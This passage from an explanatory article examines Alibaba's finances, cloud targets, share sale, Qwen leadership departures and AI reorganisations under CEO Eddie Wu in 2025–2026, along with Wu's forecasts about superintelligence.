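Alibaba's quarter was similar. Interest and investment income came to 73.3 billion yuan, more than the company's net profit, and most of the increase came from higher valuations of shareholdings. Operations brought in 15.7 billion yuan in cash, according to 陈, while Alibaba spent 50.5 billion on capital expenditure. The difference of 34.8 billion is close to the reported outflow, which includes some small adjustments.

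Adjusted net profit, which excludes such investment gains, better reflects how the business performed. It was 19.9 billion yuan, up 92% but well below the 26.6 billion that analysts had expected. The increase was large partly because heavy food delivery losses had depressed the figure a year earlier. Over the six months to September, adjusted profit fell by 7.4%, according to METROHK's *阿里半年收入增9%，盈利實質跌7%* (2026).

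The outflow had lasted for some time. The amounts below are in billions of yuan.

| Quarter ending | Cash from operations | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 31.4 | 13.7 |
| September 2025 | 10.1 | −21.8 |
| March 2026 | 9.4 | −17.3 |
| June 2026 | 22.9 | −44.7 |
| September 2026 | 15.7 | −34.5 |

The causes changed over this period. For the September 2025 quarter, Alibaba (2025) cited quick commerce and cloud infrastructure. In March 2026, Alibaba added the cost of attracting users to its Qwen app. By June, cloud infrastructure was the main cause.

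Alibaba can afford this for a while. It reported 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June 2026, about 99 billion less than nine months earlier. At the September quarter's rate of outflow, the money would last more than three years, not counting debt repayments.

Cloud revenue grew by 53% in the quarter, and the cloud segment's adjusted operating profit more than doubled to 8.8 billion yuan, or 14.5% of its revenue. But the separate segment that contains the AI laboratory and the Qwen apps lost 10.5 billion yuan, up from 3.4 billion a year earlier. Together, the two segments lost about 1.7 billion yuan.

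### Growth targets and the 20-gigawatt goal

Wu's main target is for Alibaba Cloud to earn more than $100 billion a year from outside customers by 2030, with a profit margin of 20%. The September 2026 quarter's cloud revenue, multiplied by four, comes to about 244 billion yuan, or $36 billion. To get from there to $100 billion in four years, revenue would have to grow by about 29% a year:

(100 ÷ 36.4)^(1/4) ≈ 1.29

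This is the lowest possible estimate, because the $36 billion includes sales to other parts of Alibaba. If outside customers account for three-quarters of it, for example, Alibaba would start from about $27 billion and need to grow about 38% a year. Both rates are below the current 64% growth in outside sales, but Alibaba would have to sustain either one for four years on a growing base.

Wu told investors to expect cloud growth of 30% to 45% in the fiscal year starting in April 2027. 王 reported this as a cut from an earlier forecast of 50%, while Yicai Global wrote that the target "remains" in this range. Either way, the forecast was below the 53% growth that Alibaba had just reported. According to 饶, Wu cited new export controls on computing power and uncertain supplies, and expected growth of more than 50% to return in the second half of 2028.

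Wu also said that Alibaba might lower its long-term goal for computing capacity and its overall investment plan. Both 饶, writing for Tencent News, and 王 presented this as a possibility based on an early assessment, but only 王 connected it with the 20-gigawatt goal. 饶 reported that Wu spoke of changing policies on computing power across the world and their effect on data centres in China and abroad, a broader concern than US chip rules alone.

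Reports of the same call disagree about when spending will peak. According to Yicai Global, Wu said that Alibaba was moving past its period of heaviest investment. But 饶 reported that spending would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and that cash flow would turn positive in the second half of 2028. 饶's account is more specific and fits better with the plan to start producing the V900 in 2027.

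### Investors' doubts and Wu's reply

On 23 August 2026 Alibaba announced that it would raise HK$80 billion (about $10.2 billion) for AI by selling 710 million new shares at HK$112.70 each, 8.4% below the previous closing price of HK$123. It was the company's first share sale of this kind since its Hong Kong listing in 2019 (Dina, 2026, *Alibaba shares fell 8.4%. Then Joe Tsai and Eddie Wu went shopping*). Investors were uneasy, and the next day the shares fell to about the sale price, their biggest one-day drop in more than a year.

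Selling new shares below the market price makes existing shares worth slightly less. Alibaba had roughly 19 billion shares, judging by its market value in June, so selling another 710 million at a discount of HK$10.30 would cost existing shareholders only about HK$0.37 a share, or 0.3%. Most of the fall must have had other causes. Investors may have taken the sale as a sign that AI would cost more than they had thought, or they may have been unwilling to pay HK$123 when others were paying HK$112.70. At the lower price, investors asked for nearly three times as many shares as were on offer.

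The money, about 68 billion yuan, would last less than six months at the current rate of spending. Alibaba's free cash outflow over the June and September quarters was 79 billion yuan.

Wu responds that an AI cloud business has to spend first because it cannot sell computing power it has not yet built. He regards the return as fairly certain and expects Alibaba to recover its investment within three years. In August he predicted that AI-related products would reach annualised revenue of $10 billion in the September quarter, according to Yicai Global's *Jack Ma Invests USD76 Million to Raise Stake in Alibaba, Source Says*. Alibaba beat that forecast, reporting 17.9 billion yuan for the quarter, or about $10.7 billion a year. This supports his view of demand, but the three-year payback also depends on prices, running costs and how long the chips stay useful, and most of the equipment is too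 new to test it.

On the day of the fall, Wu also bought 350,000 shares himself for about HK$40 million, and Tsai spent about HK$80 million on shares. By the end of the next day, the two men had invested about HK$200 million in total. Wu's first purchase equaled roughly 7% of his 495 million yuan pay for the previous fiscal year. It gave him more to lose if the plan fails, but it was small compared with both his income and the HK$80 billion that Alibaba was asking others to provide.

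The doubts remained when Alibaba reported its results in November. By then, its shares had lost almost half their value since the start of 2026, according to METROHK. Tencent's shares were also at their lowest in a year, so Alibaba's own plans were probably not the only cause. Alibaba's New York shares rose more than 3% before the market opened on the day of the results, then closed 1.26% lower after Wu spoke about slower cloud growth and the possible cut to the data centre goal.

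## Taking direct charge of AI, 2025–2026

Wu was responsible for Alibaba's AI models from his first day as chief executive, but others ran the work. Lin Junyang led the team that builds Qwen, Alibaba's main family of models. He reported to Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, according to Caixin Global (2026). Zhou also headed Tongyi Lab, the research unit that contained the Qwen team. Between March and June 2026, Wu took over leadership of this work himself.

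A year earlier, Wu was still only setting the direction. In a May 2025 letter, he urged employees to "start over" like founders and said Alibaba would concentrate its resources (TechNode, 2025). Jack Ma had told staff that April that Wu saw a chance to turn Alibaba into a world-class technology company and not just a shopping business. In *阿里AI大集权，为什么是吴泳铭？*, 徐婷 (2026) quotes Ma's remark and counts eight letters from Wu to all staff between September 2023 and April 2026, the last two of which changed who was in charge of AI.

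### The Qwen departures

Lin resigned on 3 March 2026 and announced it on X just after midnight: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." He was one of Alibaba's youngest senior engineers and had joined in 2019, straight from university. Yu Bowen left the same day. He had run post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned from a large body of text and teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Hui Binyuan, who led work on coding models, had already gone to Meta in January, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026), which translates reports by the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr. Some accounts place Hui's exit in March, probably because he posted "bye qwen, me too" after Lin's announcement.

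None of the three gave a reason in these posts. Lin later told his colleagues to keep working as planned. *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) reports that Li Kaixin, another contributor who left, wrote only of pride in the team.

Alibaba called an emergency meeting on 4 March, at which Wu, Zhou Jingren and the head of personnel, Jiang Fang, took questions. They said they were expanding the Qwen team and that internal politics had nothing to do with the changes. Jiang admitted that management had explained its plans badly. The next day Wu accepted Lin's resignation in a letter to staff. According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026), he promised more money for research and hiring, and said Alibaba would keep releasing open-source models, which anyone can download. He also formed a task force with Zhou and Wu Zeming, the group's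 chief technology officer, to find resources across the company for model development.

LatePost reported that Tongyi Lab planned to split Lin's team into separate groups for pre-training, post-training and other functions, which would have left him with less to manage. Lin, however, had argued that the people responsible for these stages should work more closely together. The timing and his known views make this the best-supported explanation, but LatePost relied on unnamed sources and said only that the plan had probably played a part.

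There is less evidence for other explanations of Lin's departure. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, suggested that Alibaba had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, but Willison had not confirmed this. The researcher was Zhou Hao, who took over post-training from Yu. On the day of the meeting, 36Kr reported that Alibaba was still discussing his exact role. LatePost also reported that some executives considered the new Qwen3.5 model a "half-finished product", and that others wondered whether free models were hurting sales of paid ones. Neither report shows that these complaints drove Lin out.

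It is also unclear how much Wu knew. 36Kr's account of the meeting opens with "I should have known about this earlier", which appears to be a quote from him. It could refer to the resignation, the planned split or the team's other complaints.

### Three reorganisations in twelve weeks

On 16 March Wu announced Alibaba Token Hub, a business group that combined five AI units. He wrote to staff, "I will lead ATH directly", using the group's initials. A token is a small piece of text or other data, often a word or part of one, that an AI model reads or produces. Wu gave the group the task of creating, delivering and applying tokens, and each unit has a part in this, as PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy* set out:

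- Tongyi Lab creates tokens by building the models.
- The Model-as-a-Service (MaaS) business delivers them by selling other companies access to models over the internet.
- The Qwen unit applies them in an assistant for consumers.
- The Wukong unit applies them in a system that carries out office work for companies.
- The AI Innovation unit looks for new uses.

On 8 April Wu set up a group-wide technology committee, which he chaired, and divided the technical work among its three other members. Zhou Jingren became chief AI architect and led model development in the business unit that replaced Tongyi Lab. Li Feifei, a database specialist (not the Stanford researcher of the same name), took over Zhou's cloud post, with responsibility for cloud technology and AI infrastructure. Wu Zeming remained group chief technology officer and focused on the AI platforms that Alibaba's businesses share, according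 to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit*.

This arrangement lasted two months. On 8 June Alibaba merged Zhou's unit with Future Life Lab, a research team in the Chinese shopping business, to form Token Foundry. Dou (2026) reported in *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit* that Future Life Lab had made HappyHorse, a video generator that topped an independent ranking soon after its release in April. Token Foundry is part of Token Hub and ranks alongside the Qwen and Wukong units, according to DoNews' *成立Token Foundry事业部，阿里大模型加速冲刺SOTA* (2026). Wu heads the group and also directly runs Token Foundry, the unit that builds the models.

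| Date in 2026 | New body | Wu's position in it | Zhou Jingren's main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Alibaba Token Hub | Head | Head of Tongyi Lab and technology chief of Alibaba Cloud |
| 8 April | Group technology committee | Chair | Head of model development |
| 8 June | Token Foundry | Head | Chief scientist |

As chief scientist, Zhou is setting up a new institute for long-term AI research. Alibaba presented this as a promotion, and iFeng's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026) describes the title as the highest academic rank in the company's technical staff. But the move also took him away from the models he had helped build from the start, only two months after Wu put him in full charge of them.

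### Why Wu organised the work around tokens

Wu expects AI agents to do much of the work people now do on computers. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. A chatbot might read and write 1,000 tokens to answer a question about an invoice. An agent that checks the invoice against an order, looks up the supplier and drafts a reply might take 20 steps of 5,000 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens. At a price of 2 yuan per million tokens, the provider would earn 0.002 yuan for the answer and 0.2 yuan for the finished task.

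He also thinks companies will pay for tokens from a different budget. On an earnings call on 19 March, he said that companies had traditionally spent only about 5% of their revenue on cloud services and software, according to a transcript from VectorShift. If agents do ordinary work, companies can treat tokens as a cost of production, like labour or materials, and may spend several times as much.

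The other reason is technical. Early models learned mostly from fixed collections of data, but Wu told analysts that agents improve through use. When an agent attempts a real task, its developers can see where it failed and train the next model on similar cases. A better model then attracts more users, who supply more cases. This works only if the model and application teams cooperate closely, which was his main argument for putting them in one group. Asked to rank his aims, Wu put building the strongest models first, according to a translation of the call by Momentum Asia (2026).

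Token use is a poor measure of income. Competition has pushed the price of tokens down sharply in China, where leading models cost up to 10 or 20 times less than American ones, as Hall reported in *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group*. Wu said that token use on Alibaba's model platform had grown sixfold in three months. If the price had fallen by five-sixths over the same period, revenue would not have grown. Alibaba is also well behind ByteDance in token use. According to 徐婷, ByteDance's Doubao models were processing more than 120 trillion tokens a day by March 2026.

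### The case for and against Wu running model development

Alibaba's chief executive takes charge of its AI models himself, while Tencent and ByteDance each give that job to a senior AI scientist who reports to top management. The best argument for Alibaba's arrangement is that a cloud manager with a sales target has good reason to give computing power to paying customers first, and only somebody above both the cloud business and the laboratory can decide that training the next model matters more. At the March meeting, Qwen staff asked why start-ups could easily rent capacity from Alibaba Cloud while their own team did not have enough. Zhou Jingren blamed "historical reasons" and said a broader plan was on the way. Separate units also left about half of Alibaba's computing capacity idle over the Lunar New Year holiday, according to the summary published with Caixin Global's *Alibaba Overhauls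 Its AI Strategy in High-Stakes Agent Race* (2026).

Wu still settles disputes over chips as chief executive, because Token Hub does not include the data centres or the chip unit. Taking direct charge of the models may help him see what the researchers need, but he already had the authority to give them more chips.

Alibaba's AI teams were duplicating work. The Qwen team had built image and speech models although Tongyi Lab had other teams for both, and it had started its own infrastructure group for work that Alibaba Cloud used to handle. Meanwhile, Future Life Lab was developing video models in the shopping business. Zhou could have fixed the overlaps within his own laboratory, but merging it with a team from another business needed Wu.

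Decisions may also have become faster. Alibaba released three models between 30 March and 2 April, about two weeks after it formed Token Hub, but the teams must have begun work on them well before then, so the releases came too soon to credit to the new structure.

The main argument against the arrangement is that too much depends on Wu. He also has to run a company with large e-commerce and cloud businesses, and nothing in his documented career involved training large AI models. Sun (2026) argues in *Alibaba Aims to Become a “Token Factory” in the AI Agent Era* that management split up the Qwen team partly to rely less on any one researcher. If so, it has replaced dependence on a researcher with dependence on Wu. It is also harder for anyone inside Alibaba to tell him that a model strategy is failing when the strategy is his own.

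Alibaba had few researchers to spare. Cheng reports in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* that the core Qwen team had slightly more than 100 people, while ByteDance's model-building division reportedly had close to 2,000. Zhou Chang, a former technical head of Alibaba's models, had moved to ByteDance in 2024 and taken more than a dozen colleagues with him, and Yu Bowen followed in 2026. An investor told 36Kr that the latest departures could delay Qwen by six months to a year. The next few releases showed no such delay, with Qwen3.6-Plus coming out on 2 April and Qwen3.7 Max in May. Those models probably drew on work done before the departures, so Qwen4, which was still in training in September, will be a better test of their effect.

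鸿辰 (2026), in *人事动荡余波未定，阿里云新战略能兑现吗？*, points out that Alibaba changed its reporting lines for AI three times in less than 100 days, and argues that this makes it harder for a customer's technical staff to persuade their managers to choose Alibaba. Models, cloud infrastructure and chips still have separate managers, so a company that buys all three depends on how well those managers cooperate.

Lin's old job also lacked a clear successor for months. In September 2026 Alibaba made Liu Dayiheng head of the Qwen language models, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. At the March meeting, Liu had put hard questions to Wu and the other executives on behalf of the Qwen staff. His appointment is a modest sign that Alibaba employees can criticise management in public without ending their careers there.

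Evidence on management culture from DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace messaging service, is more mixed. In June 2025 a departing DingTalk product executive published a letter of nearly 10,000 characters that criticised Alibaba's reliance on performance targets and the decline of its values. Jack Ma made a rare reply (TechNode, 2025). On 11 June 2026, *Alibaba’s DingTalk chief departs after debate erupts over AI strategy* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Chen Hang had left as head of DingTalk and that Chen Yusen, a technologist, would replace him. Chen Hang had presented Wukong to the public less than three months earlier. Both episodes show that people at Alibaba argue openly about its direction, but they do not establish that Wu removed Chen Hang for disagreeing with him.

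### What Wu says AI will become

Wu sets out his long-term views at Apsara, Alibaba Cloud's annual conference. In September 2025 he described artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, as a starting point for artificial superintelligence, which would surpass human intelligence and improve itself. He wanted Qwen to become the operating system of the AI era and Alibaba Cloud its computer.

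In September 2026 Wu forecast that machines would eventually do 1,000 times as much thinking as humans, according to Yicai's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*. He said machines already do 99.9% of physical work and expected them to reach the same share of mental work, which is consistent with the 1,000-fold figure. He put their present share of mental work at less than 3%. Even if humans did no more thinking than today, machine thinking would have to grow more than 32,000-fold to reach the level he forecast. Yicai reported neither a date for this nor a way of measuring thinking, so nobody can yet check the forecast.

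Neither Yicai's report of the 2026 speech nor 徐婷's summary of the 2025 speech mentions safety or the risk of losing control of AI, although self-improving superintelligence is one of AI safety researchers' main worries. Wu's message was optimistic: "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become." He said machines would take on heavy workloads and leave people more time to create and enjoy life. On a visit to a Hangzhou school in March 2026, he had said that curiosity, empathy and physical ability would continue to set humans apart, and that machines were passive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI that improves itself.

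Alibaba's products are still far from what Wu describes. By September 2026 it was selling software for building and managing agents and running Qwen3.8 Max commercially on its own chips. More than a hundred corporate customers had connected to its new computing system in a little over 30 days, though 鸿辰 cautions that connecting to a system doesn't mean using it every day. Alibaba was still planning Qwen4.5 and Qwen5, which may have 5 to 10 trillion parameters.
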